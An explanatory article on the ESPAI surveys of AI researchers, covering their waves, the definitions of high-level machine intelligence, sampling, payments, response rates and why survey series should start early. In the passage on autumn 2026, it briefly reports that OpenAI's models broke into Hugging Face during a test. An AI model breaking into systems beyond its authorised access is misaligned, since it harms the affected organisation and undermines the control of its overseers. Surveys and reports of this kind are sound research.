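# Surveying AI researchers before the answers are in demand: how early survey series are run and what they add to forecasts of AI progress

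## What the surveys of AI researchers are and when they were run

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI researchers estimate when machines will reach various levels of ability and how good or bad the consequences may be for humanity. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

The surveys of AI researchers are forecasting surveys of experts. They collect probabilities and dates, which later events can show to be wrong, unlike the attitudes collected in an ordinary opinion poll. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of ways to predict when AI will match people in every area, names respondents' first-hand knowledge of the technical work as the strength of such surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) are more guarded about their own method in *Thousands of AI Authors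 on the Future of AI*, the preprint on the 2023 wave. Their respondents are experts in AI but have no known special skill at forecasting, so Grace and colleagues want the answers read alongside other evidence, such as hardware trends and economic models.

### One respondent's answer

A hypothetical respondent in October 2023 is asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly the point at which machines can do everything people do for a living. Her form lists probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and beside each she enters the number of years until she would give HLMI that chance of existing. If she enters 5, 20 and 60, she is giving HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2083.

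In her middle answer, she gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2043, which is easy to misread as a prediction that it will arrive that year. She gives a 40% chance that it will arrive in the four decades after 2043, and a 10% chance that it will arrive later or never.

This format, the fixed-probabilities question, lists three probabilities, and respondents give the number of years for each. Half of the respondents instead get a fixed-years question, which lists the years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI), and they give the probabilities. Both formats give the researchers three points on a curve showing how one person's probability rises over time.

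To combine the answers, they fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then average the curves. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the result the aggregate forecast. If there were only two respondents, and one gave HLMI a 30% chance by 2040 and the other gave it 70%, the aggregate forecast for 2040 would be 50%. In the 2023 wave, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, and the aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2047. This doesn't mean that half of the respondents expected HLMI before 2047 and half after.

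### HLMI, full automation of labor, and milestones

Such a figure depends on what the respondents took HLMI to be. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the definition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the preprint: HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore any respect in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. They were also asked to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do the work counts even if nobody uses it. Finally, they were asked to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so their answers leave out the chance that, say, a major war stops research.

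Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, adapted this demanding standard from an earlier poll, which Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had put to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. In that poll, a machine qualified if it could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace, Salvatier and colleagues replaced "most human professions" with all tasks and added the condition about cost. They point out that the looser definitions in earlier surveys should, other things being equal, lead to earlier dates. Anyone comparing an ESPAI date with a date for "human-level AI" from another source should therefore check the definitions first.

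Some respondents answer a question about occupations instead of the one about tasks. An occupation is fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labor (FAOL) means that this holds for every occupation. Like HLMI, FAOL requires only that someone could build the machines, so it can occur without mass unemployment. Both definitions also disregard the advantage of being human on a jury. Only the HLMI question comes with the instruction to assume undisrupted science.

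In every wave, respondents have answered the HLMI and FAOL questions differently, although the two concepts are nearly the same in principle, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the answers differ. A careful account of the results therefore always names the question each date comes from.

HLMI and FAOL both describe distant and very general conditions. Most of the forecasting questions are about milestones, which are narrow tasks such as folding laundry, writing a good high-school history essay or building a payment processing website. There were 32 milestones in 2016 and 39 in 2023. A milestone counts as feasible once a laboratory with top-level resources could get a machine to do the task in less than a year if it chose to try. A task can meet that condition well before any product exists, and even if no laboratory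 has tried it. Still, milestones are the part of the survey that someone can hope to check within a few years.

Respondents also assign probabilities, totaling 100%, to five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. They estimate how much slower AI would have progressed with half the funding or half the researchers, and they rate on a five-point scale how much society should prioritize AI safety research, which aims to reduce the risks from AI systems.

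To keep the 2016 survey and its successors short, the survey software gives each person a random subset of the questions. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes. In 2023, each respondent estimated dates for four of the 39 milestones, so each milestone received around 250 estimates, and 774 people answered the question about full automation of labor (FAOL). The total number of respondents in a wave is therefore usually far larger than the number whose answers produced a given result.

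### The four waves

For each wave (round) of ESPAI, the survey team gathered the names of people who had published at leading venues in the previous year and emailed those whose addresses they could find. The venues are mostly conferences, because that is where most machine learning research appears. The first two waves drew only on the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, formerly NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2023 AI Impacts added the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), two conferences that cover a wider range of AI topics (AAAI and IJCAI), and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR).

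| Wave | Field dates | Venues sampled (year of the papers) | Respondents | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | NIPS, ICML (2015) | 352 | May 2017 (preprint); 2018 (journal) |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (2021) | 738 | 4 August 2022 (web page); October 2025 (journal, with the 2023 wave) |
| 2023 | 11 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR (2022) | 2,778 | January 2024 (preprint); October 2025 (journal) |
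| 2024 | December 2024 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR (2023) | 1,580 | September 2026 |

The journal paper dates the 2023 wave from 5 October, when the first announcement emails went out, and the invitations followed from 11 October. The title of the 2024 results on the AI Impacts home page confirms the number of respondents. The 2024 field date, venues and month of publication come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site. That article is the only source for the month of publication, and the month given may be slightly later than the actual one.

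The respondent counts also do not all measure the same thing. The 2023 figure of 2,778 is everyone who answered at least one question, and the 2022 figure of 738 likewise includes people who stopped partway. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. Part of the apparent drop from 2023 to 2024 therefore comes from stricter counting.

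Six years passed between the first and second waves, about sixteen months between the second and third, and fourteen between the third and fourth. The delay between the last response and the first publication varied even more. AI Impacts published the 2022 results the day after the survey closed, while the 2016 results took almost eleven months and the 2024 results about twenty-one.

For each wave, AI Impacts drew up a new list of current authors at its venues, a design statisticians call a repeated cross-section. Each wave shows the field at that date, including newcomers. But when the answers change between waves, the cause may be that researchers changed their minds or that different people are now doing the research.

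A panel removes that ambiguity by asking the same people the same questions each time, but it loses members over time and misses people who join the field after it starts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs one called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

The surveys around ESPAI also include parts of a panel, in which the same people are asked again. In 2019 a team led by Baobao Zhang, one of the researchers behind the 2016 wave, ran a survey that changed many of the questions, so it fits poorly into the main series. But people who had also answered in 2016 got exactly the question they had answered then, according to a team member's comment under *2022 ai expert survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) records that the researchers wrote again that year to everyone who had completed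 the 2016 or the 2019 survey, to form a "matched panel". The figures in the table are for the cross-sections.

### Who ran the series, and who paid

Katja Grace, co-founder and lead researcher of AI Impacts, has led all four waves. She told TIME for its September 2024 profile, *Katja Grace*, that she does not enjoy running the survey, though she considers it important.

The 2016 wave was a joint project with Oxford and Yale. Grace was then also at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, as were Owain Evans and Allan Dafoe. Dafoe had a second post in political science at Yale, where Zhang worked, and John Salvatier was at AI Impacts. The 2022 team was smaller. Grace ran the survey with Ben Weinstein-Raun, and Zach Stein-Perlman and Salvatier joined in the analysis. The 2023 team was larger and included Harlan Stewart, Stephen Thomas and Richard Korzekwa of AI Impacts,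 the computer scientist Jan Brauner of Oxford, and Julia Sandkühler of the psychology department at the University of Bonn, whose ethics committee approved the survey. The team also preregistered the survey, publicly filing the plan for it and its analysis beforehand.

These researchers are themselves involved in the debate that their results inform. In 2022 Grace tested invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation known for its warnings about advanced AI. She acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the affiliations on an invitation can link the survey to the AI safety community, which could in principle affect who answers.

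Records of how the surveys were funded are patchy, but the 2022 wave is the best documented. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, encouraged the project and was going to pay for it, but FTX went bankrupt and the grant never came.

Much of the cost of these surveys is paying respondents. The 2016 team offered a reward. In 2023 AI Impacts offered everyone $50, or an equal donation to charity, after a trial in which the paid group responded at a much higher rate. Grace mentions about 2,000 payments totaling $100,000.

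She responds to the suspicion that the survey leans towards what its funders want to hear by saying that money for this work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone. She adds that it would be odd to spend so much on reducing bias and then reintroduce it for a donor's sake. Her argument about incentives is sensible, but the AI Impacts FAQ doesn't include a list of donors and amounts that would let outsiders test it.

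### Ahead of demand

The first respondents filled in the survey in May 2016, when AI Impacts was, as Grace puts it, "extremely non-famous" and few people outside the field were asking what AI researchers expected. The survey was ahead of demand only in the sense that the researchers running it collected the answers before governments, newspapers or the public had much use for them. After the results came out, the 2016 paper was, by Grace's account, among the most discussed papers of 2017 in any field.

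Grace and colleagues list what had happened in the year before their October 2023 survey: ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, two open letters about the dangers of AI had gathered many signatures, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union had begun to work on regulation. Journalists now wanted to know what researchers thought, and the 2022 survey was already available. It had closed months before ChatGPT appeared, but its page lists ten notable citations, nine of them from 2023. The 2023 survey's results made headlines as soon as they came out in January 2024. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critical article in Scientific American, described a "once-obscure field" that suddenly had to deal with questions about humanity's future.

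The attention in autumn 2026 has a more alarmed tone. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, suggests that the two months up to mid-September may be remembered as the time when fears of an AI catastrophe entered public consciousness. In late July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and in September the head of its rival Anthropic called for slower development. Portfolio presented the 2024 wave as evidence that such worries among researchers were nothing new. It could do so because the answers dated from December 2024 and could be compared with a first measurement from 2016, which no one could have collected retrospectively in 2026.

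## Deciding to start before there is demand

Researchers were asked about human-level machines long before 2016. In the oldest poll in Müller and Bostrom's review of earlier work, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States in 1972. He also asked whether intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

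The next polls in the review took place at conferences. In 2006 the organizers of AI@50, an anniversary meeting at Dartmouth College, gave participants wireless voting devices and asked them 39 multiple-choice questions over three days. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel handed out paper forms at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad rather than specialized abilities. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom did the same at the Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford in 2011.

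Müller and Bostrom then wrote to about 550 people in four groups. Two groups had attended conferences, one in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other in Oxford on AGI. The third was the membership of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

| Poll | Who answered | What they were dating | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
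| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists in or close to machine intelligence | "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" | 5 years: 0%; 10 years: 1%; 20 years: 17%; 50 years: 19%; more than 50 years: 25% |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 conference participants | The earliest that machines could simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence" | Within 50 years: 23 people; later: 50; never: 50 |
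| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 conference participants | Three abilities, each with a 50% chance | Third-grade school exam: 2030; Turing test: 2040; Nobel-level research: 2045 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 conference participants (41% of those asked) | A 50% chance of "human-level machine intelligence" | Median: 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people (31% of those asked) | A 50% chance of a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical human | Median: 2040 |

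### Why these polls do not form a series

Read as a series, the table seems to show researchers repeatedly revising their forecasts, but the dates could shift this way without any researcher changing their mind. In 2006, four in five researchers put human-level machines more than fifty years away or ruled them out. The date was about 2040 in 2009, then moved to 2050 and back to 2040. The first wave of ESPAI would move it again, to 2061.

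Part of the movement comes from differences between the questions. At AGI-09, the same 21 people gave dates fifteen years apart, depending on whether a machine had to pass a school exam for nine-year-olds or do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The AI@50 question set a broader condition than either, and it asked participants to pick a range of years for the earliest possible date. Their answers can't be converted into the year at which they think the chance reaches 50%.

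Müller and Bostrom's survey shows the effect of the sample most clearly, because all four groups got the same question. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among the AGI conference participants, 2048 among the Thessaloniki participants and 2050 in each of the other two groups. The AGI participants supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and the overall median was also 2040. Only 26 of about 250 members of the Greek association replied. If its members had replied at the same rate as the AGI participants, they would have supplied about 160 answers, and the overall median would probably have been later.

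The groups differed even more about the consequences. On average, AGI participants gave an extremely bad outcome a 24% probability, compared with 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. A change in the mix of respondents could therefore look like a large change in how worried the field is.

Müller and Bostrom knew about this problem and worded their questions to allow some comparison with earlier polls. The closest match is the 2011 Oxford poll, which also asked when the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. But that poll asked about "human-level" intelligence, a level respondents had to define for themselves, whereas Müller and Bostrom asked about professions. They proposed repeating their exact questionnaire later to see how opinion changed.

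### The reasons given in 2016

In their paper on the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues justified the survey by its usefulness to policymakers. They expected AI to have "massive social consequences". Self-driving vehicles, for example, might replace millions of driving jobs and force governments to rebuild infrastructure and adapt laws. They also mentioned policing, military technology and marketing. They argued that public policy could adapt only if someone anticipated these changes. Trends in computing hardware and AI performance could supply some of the evidence, and they regarded expert predictions as "crucial additional information".

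The 2016 survey team did not announce a series. For further work, they suggested surveying a broader range of experts and using the data to make better forecasts, and they promised to share the survey file so that others could replicate the study. This suggests that creating a baseline for later surveys was at most a secondary motive. Someone starting today would not need to be sure of a second wave either, as long as they keep the questions, the rules for selecting respondents and the raw answers in a form another team could use.

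### Arguments for an early start

The main argument for starting early is that nobody can collect past opinion later. Michie's poll shows how little can remain even when a poll was run. He described the participants in a single phrase, and the percentages in the table, which Müller and Bostrom took from his graph, add up to only 62%. The AI@50 results were never published and survive because the organizers still had them when Müller and Bostrom asked.

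Old articles and interviews can substitute for a survey. By 2015, AI Impacts had compiled web pages on earlier surveys and individual predictions, according to the reference list of *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Baobao Zhang and colleagues' paper on their 2019 survey. But people who publish predictions are a self-selected group. Their writings can show what prominent researchers believed in a given year, but not much about how opinion was distributed across the field.

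Another substitute is to ask researchers what they used to expect, but it is a poor one because people who know how events turned out tend to recall having expected them. Many researchers would also have nothing to recall. The median respondent in 2016 had been in the field for six years, and if that is still roughly true, most researchers surveyed in 2026 were not yet working in AI in 2016. Grace and colleagues did ask one question about the past, which was whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of the respondent's career. 67% chose the second half and 10% the first. These answers are a useful record of how the past looked in 2016, but they don't show what the same people had expected when their careers began.

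An early start also gives researchers time to find faults in their questions. Müller and Bostrom later admitted that they should have defined "most human professions", and the stricter 2016 definition avoids the problem. The 2016 team interviewed machine learning researchers to develop its questions and ran pilot studies, but the results still surprised the team. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, but of full automation of labor only within 122 years.

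Finding a faulty question early helps less than it seems to, because a team that repairs the question can no longer compare the new answers with the old ones. The gap between the dates for full automation and HLMI was still there eight years later. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 wave the date for full automation was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. The early discovery did help readers of the 2016 paper, who knew not to rely on either date alone.

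Specialists were already arguing about the dangers of superintelligent AI when the first wave ran, and some respondents must have known it. This qualifies the argument that early answers come before public controversy. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines that surpass people, had come out in 2014. In September 2016, less than three months after the first wave closed, MIT Technology Review ran an article whose headline denied that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

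Survey respondents in 2016 were under little pressure compared with those in autumn 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on a poll of the general public in mid-September, after a run of warnings from people in the industry. A researcher who answers a survey in such a month may be reporting a considered view, reacting to the news, or taking a side. Controversy can also improve answers by making people think harder. With answers from before and after the controversy, analysts can at least see whether they differ.

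Finally, forecasts take time to become checkable. In 2016 the aggregate forecasts gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, so those forecasts could be checked by 2026. Grace and colleagues pointed out at the time that these milestones would provide evidence about the reliability of individual experts. A survey that first asked such questions in 2026 could not be checked in the same way until 2036. This argument applies only to the narrow tasks, though, because a good record on essay writing or translation would be weak evidence about a date for HLMI, which is much further away and depends on far more.

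### Arguments against

People who start a survey series early have to guess which questions will matter later. The 2016 team guessed well when they included three questions about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that can do AI research rapidly improve themselves. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every task within two years of HLMI. By 2026 self-improving systems were a subject of public debate. Whether developers should slow down had become just as prominent a question, but the 2016 team didn't ask about it, so nobody knows how many researchers would have favoured slowing down ten years earlier.

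Choosing questions in advance has another drawback. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that prediction surveys hide the uncertainty and the variety of views among scientists. When they let researchers name their concerns in an open question, only 3% mentioned existential risk. Asking for the probability of a catastrophe gets a number from everyone who answers, including people who would never have thought of the subject themselves. This objection applies whenever a survey is run, but it matters most for an early series, because the team has to keep the original questions for as long as it wants to compare results between waves. Adding an open question to each wave would be an easy way to notice what the fixed ones miss.

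Definitions age as well. In 2009 a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, seemed a reasonable marker of human-level ability, and Müller and Bostrom still counted it as a merit that their definition very likely implied passing one. Few people would now use it as a stand-in for the ability to do every job. The 2016 definition of HLMI has held up better, probably because it is so demanding. A standard stops being useful once people disagree about whether machines have already met it, and that happens later with a strict standard. But most people no longer use the survey's term, and readers have to be told each time that HLMI isn't AGI.

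The respondents may also have no ability to forecast at all, a possibility Grace and colleagues raised themselves. They cited Philip Tetlock's long-term study of political experts, whose predictions were worse than crude extrapolations from past data, and acknowledged that scientific breakthroughs might be even harder to predict. But they gave three reasons for optimism: progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular over long periods, AI performance on some tasks had shown similar trends, and the average of many predictions tends to be more accurate than a randomly chosen individual's.

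None of this shows that AI researchers use those trends when they answer. Müller and Bostrom noted a more specific reason for doubt, which is that predictions of human-level AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead no matter when people are asked. Testing that claim takes a series of polls. According to the dates Portfolio lists for the four waves, researchers put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The distance shrank by 27 years in an eight-year period, so they weren't just repeating a customary number. Someone who polled them only in 2023 might have taken the answer of 24 years as confirmation of the pattern. The shrinking distance doesn't prove that the later dates are more accurate. Checking that requires forecasts that have come due.

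The last objection is that people will treat the numbers as knowledge. Müller and Bostrom stressed that they wanted to "gauge the perception" and asked readers to treat the results with some caution. In the next paragraph they concluded that experts think superintelligence is likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, and that this was reason enough to do research on it. If researchers draw policy conclusions that quickly from their own survey, we can't expect newspapers to be more careful. Scientific American recalls that the headlines of January 2024 all made some version of the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

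The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and added that merely formulating it was a waste of time. He worried that asking for a date suggests there will be one. This objection has some force when a survey is the only source of numbers on its subject, as early surveys often are. But waiting doesn't remove the danger. Someone will supply numbers when demand for them is high, and a first poll taken during a controversy can't be compared with earlier results.

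### What two later studies can and cannot show

The news site Cybernews ran such a poll from 1 to 9 October 2026. It surveyed 103 people online who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning, whether peer-reviewed or preprint. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, says 44% of the group were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America, and notes that the poll isn't a consensus of the scientific community.

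The survey asked timely questions about AGI, the pace of AI development and the risk of catastrophe. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22% of respondents thought AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. On frontier AI, the most advanced systems in development, 39% wanted slower progress, 16% wanted a temporary halt and 25% wanted to keep the current pace. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report, also reports that more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century.

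Each of the 103 respondents accounts for about one percentage point. Even if Cybernews had drawn them at random, the 39% who wanted slower progress would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Neither report gives the number of people invited, so the response rate is unknown.

The poll shows what some researchers thought in one tense week, but not whether their views had changed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, evidently describes the same poll and introduces it as a sign that unease is "no longer confined" to a small group of safety campaigners. "No longer" implies a change, but the poll includes no earlier measurement to support that.

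Borrowing an earlier figure from another survey would be worse. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents to the 2024 wave of ESPAI gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The October 2026 figure of "more than four in ten" comes from Cybernews, which asked about a catastrophe within the century and recruited its respondents differently. The lower figure is therefore not good evidence that researchers became calmer during those two alarming years. The comparison has the same defects as the table of polls from before 2016.

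*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a far more careful study, had appeared in June. The University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, consulted 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

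The team found experts through its own database, participants' nominations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Each participant needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. For each of 24 risks they knew about, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, covering the next five years. They did this once assuming no further precautions and once assuming pragmatic, affordable ones. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release, explains that five years seemed near enough for grounded judgments and far enough to include risks still emerging.

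The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, if no further precautions are taken. AI systems with dangerous capabilities got the highest estimate, 21.5%. ESPAI does not cover the sources of danger in this much detail, and the experts' written reasons help explain their estimates.

The Delphi study records how participants changed their minds as they read each other's reasons, but only between September and November 2025. It has no counterpart from 2016. Saeri and colleagues call their results judgments at "a snapshot in time" and suggest that later studies follow how expert opinion develops alongside AI. They also had difficulty comparing their figures with those of earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which had set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths. The tournaments'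 estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The team acknowledges that experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, so a comparison with the conference authors in ESPAI is doubtful.

A first study also has to work out how to measure its subject while people are already waiting for the results. During pilot tests with six experts, Saeri and colleagues noticed that some AI risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year, their original threshold for a catastrophe. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the level below ending at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. A second round could close the gap, but its results would be somewhat harder to compare with the first round's. If the team does repeat the study, 2025 will become the baseline for a period that begins nine years after ESPAI's.

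### How far apart to space the waves

Starting early secures only the first point of a series, and how much the later points reveal depends on how far apart they are. Annual surveys between the first wave in 2016 and the second in 2022 would have meant five more rounds of collecting addresses, sending invitations and paying respondents, and five more requests to busy people whose goodwill the project needed. In the main result, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 wave and 2059 in the 2022 wave. Without surveys in between, there is no way to tell whether that date moved away and came back.

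The gap between the two waves makes it harder to learn what changes researchers' minds. In 2018 OpenAI published an analysis of the growing computing power behind AI. In 2019 a program beat professionals at multiplayer poker, and in 2020 another surpassed the human benchmark on a standard set of Atari video games. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites all three. The same years brought the first large language models, including GPT-3 in 2020. If one of these events led researchers to expect some milestone sooner, the two waves can show only that the shift happened between June 2016 and June 2022. The 2019 survey does not fill the gap because its questions were altered.

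The largest shift came right afterwards. The HLMI date moved twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 waves, and another five by the end of 2024. If AI Impacts had kept to a six-year interval, it would have run its third wave in 2028, and nobody would have seen the shift until then. Even then, nobody could have said whether it began with ChatGPT or with something in 2027.

Since nobody knows beforehand which years will be eventful, a sensible compromise would be to run the full survey every few years and, in each year between, ask a small fresh sample the same two or three questions. Fixing the dates in advance would also prevent a team from surveying only when AI is in the news, as Cybernews did.

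## Choosing whom to ask and getting answers

AI Impacts draws its sampling frame, the list from which it selects people to invite, from the previous year's papers at the chosen venues. A doctoral student with one paper counts the same as a professor with ten. In a 31 October 2025 FAQ on the AI Impacts blog, Grace describes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as the top-tier machine learning conferences and JMLR as the top journal, with AAAI and IJCAI often ranked half a tier lower.

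Adding four venues to the list in 2023 brought in many people whom the old list would have missed. Of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire that year, 1,375 had published at neither NeurIPS nor ICML. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held opinions similar to those of the rest.

The main practical advantage of a publication rule is that the team has the names of people who never reply and can look up who they were. Another team can also apply the same rule and get nearly the same list. Neither is possible when respondents volunteer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, which asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% range. AI researchers had given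 a median of 5% to much the same question in the 2023 wave. Self-selection is a likely cause of the difference, but the study lists others: a different population, a small change in wording, answers in ranges instead of free numbers, and two years of AI progress. Nobody can separate these causes afterwards, because there is no list of the people who chose not to attend.

### Who is not on the list

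*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. One plausible reason is that people who see little promise in AI work on something else. Payments and reminders can't correct for this, since those people are never invited.

Leaving out staff at frontier AI companies is a bigger problem because they see new capabilities first. According to Portfolio, the team behind the 2024 wave thinks these staff are probably under-represented because their employers publish less and less at the six venues. Those on the list may also be less likely to answer. In 2023, the share of respondents who worked in industry was only 61% of the share among non-respondents, though "industry" covers far more than frontier companies.

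It is hard to tell how much this omission changes the results. Portfolio mentions that the median member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. If the companies' researchers agree with their bosses, including those researchers would make ESPAI's dates earlier. But executives have commercial reasons to sound confident, and their staff may be more cautious.

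Choosing people by expertise instead of by venue can still leave a survey with few participants from frontier companies. Saeri and colleagues selected people for their Delphi study based on experience with AI risk. Of the participants whose type of employer is known, nine (4%) came from frontier companies and 45% came from universities.

In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about half, and another at 10% or more. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that Palisade itself calls the sample unrepresentative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, mostly those with something to say agreed to take part, and members of safety teams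 are over-represented. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but not how common such worry is inside the companies.

### From a name to an answer

In 2023 the ESPAI team collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers. It searched those papers, other AI publications and other sources, and found email addresses for 20,066 of the names (92%). Of these addresses, 1,607 bounced or failed, leaving 18,459 that worked. The 2022 list was much shorter, partly because it covered fewer venues. The team was also sharing the addresses it collected in 2022 with another survey, so it wrote to a randomly chosen half of the authors.

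Before the 2023 invitation, the team sent each person an announcement that invited questions, and discussed concerns with those who wrote back. The invitation contained a private link and described the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. An email about human extinction would give worried researchers an extra reason to open the survey and give those who find the idea silly a reason to delete the email.

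The invitation email didn't fully hide the survey's subject. It gave some of the team's names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, and by 2023 many researchers had already taken part in one or read about the results. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that the linked documents do little to reveal the questions about extinction. The abstract of the 2016 paper doesn't mention extinction, and the page on the 2022 results mentions it only some way down.

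On 11 October, the team began a trial with a paid and an unpaid group of about 1,000 people each. The trial led them to pay everyone $50. They included the offer in the main invitations four days later and extended it to the unpaid group. The pay was generous for a survey that they estimated took a median of 16 minutes.

Payment may reduce bias as well as increase the number of answers, because people may take part for $50 even if they don't care about the subject. Grace and colleagues support this idea with research on online employer reviews, in which incentives reduced bias. But the offer does not appeal to everyone equally. In some countries respondents could choose only the donation. $50 also means less to a well-paid company researcher than to a student, which may partly explain why industry staff answered less often.

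Most people received four reminders within a week, and the survey closed nine days after their invitation. The 2022 survey stayed open for more than seven weeks, but its response rate was only two percentage points higher. A longer deadline might still have allowed some people who were traveling or finishing a paper to respond.

### Response rates and exclusions

| Wave | Invitations | Responses | Response rate | Respondents analyzed |
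| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 352 |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 738 |
| 2023 | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% | 2,778 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 1,580 |

The number of invitations for 2022 is estimated from the other two figures. The 15% rate for 2023 excludes emails that bounced, while the 10% rate for 2024 appears to count every address. Including bounced emails, the 2023 rate would be 14%.

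ESPAI's response rates are ordinary compared with those of other surveys. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys with a median response rate of 26%. Longer invitation lists tended to get lower rates, with an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Among other surveys of AI researchers, Zhang's 2019 survey got answers from 20% of 2,652 people, and a 2022 survey of computational linguists got answers from 5% of its target population of 6,323. The length of ESPAI's list may help explain the decline in its response rate up to 2023, but not the drop in 2024, when the list was about as long as the year before. Perhaps some researchers had tired of the survey after two invitations in fourteen months.

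In 2024 the team removed 472 respondents, 23% of those who replied, because it had invited them by mistake. Portfolio does not explain the mistake, but the team may have searched for an author's address and found someone else with the same name. Removing these people is right, since the survey is meant to describe authors at six venues. But some non-respondents must also have been invited by mistake, and their number affects the response rate. The rate among authors was around 10% if the people invited by mistake replied about as often as authors did, and 8% if all of them replied, which is very unlikely.

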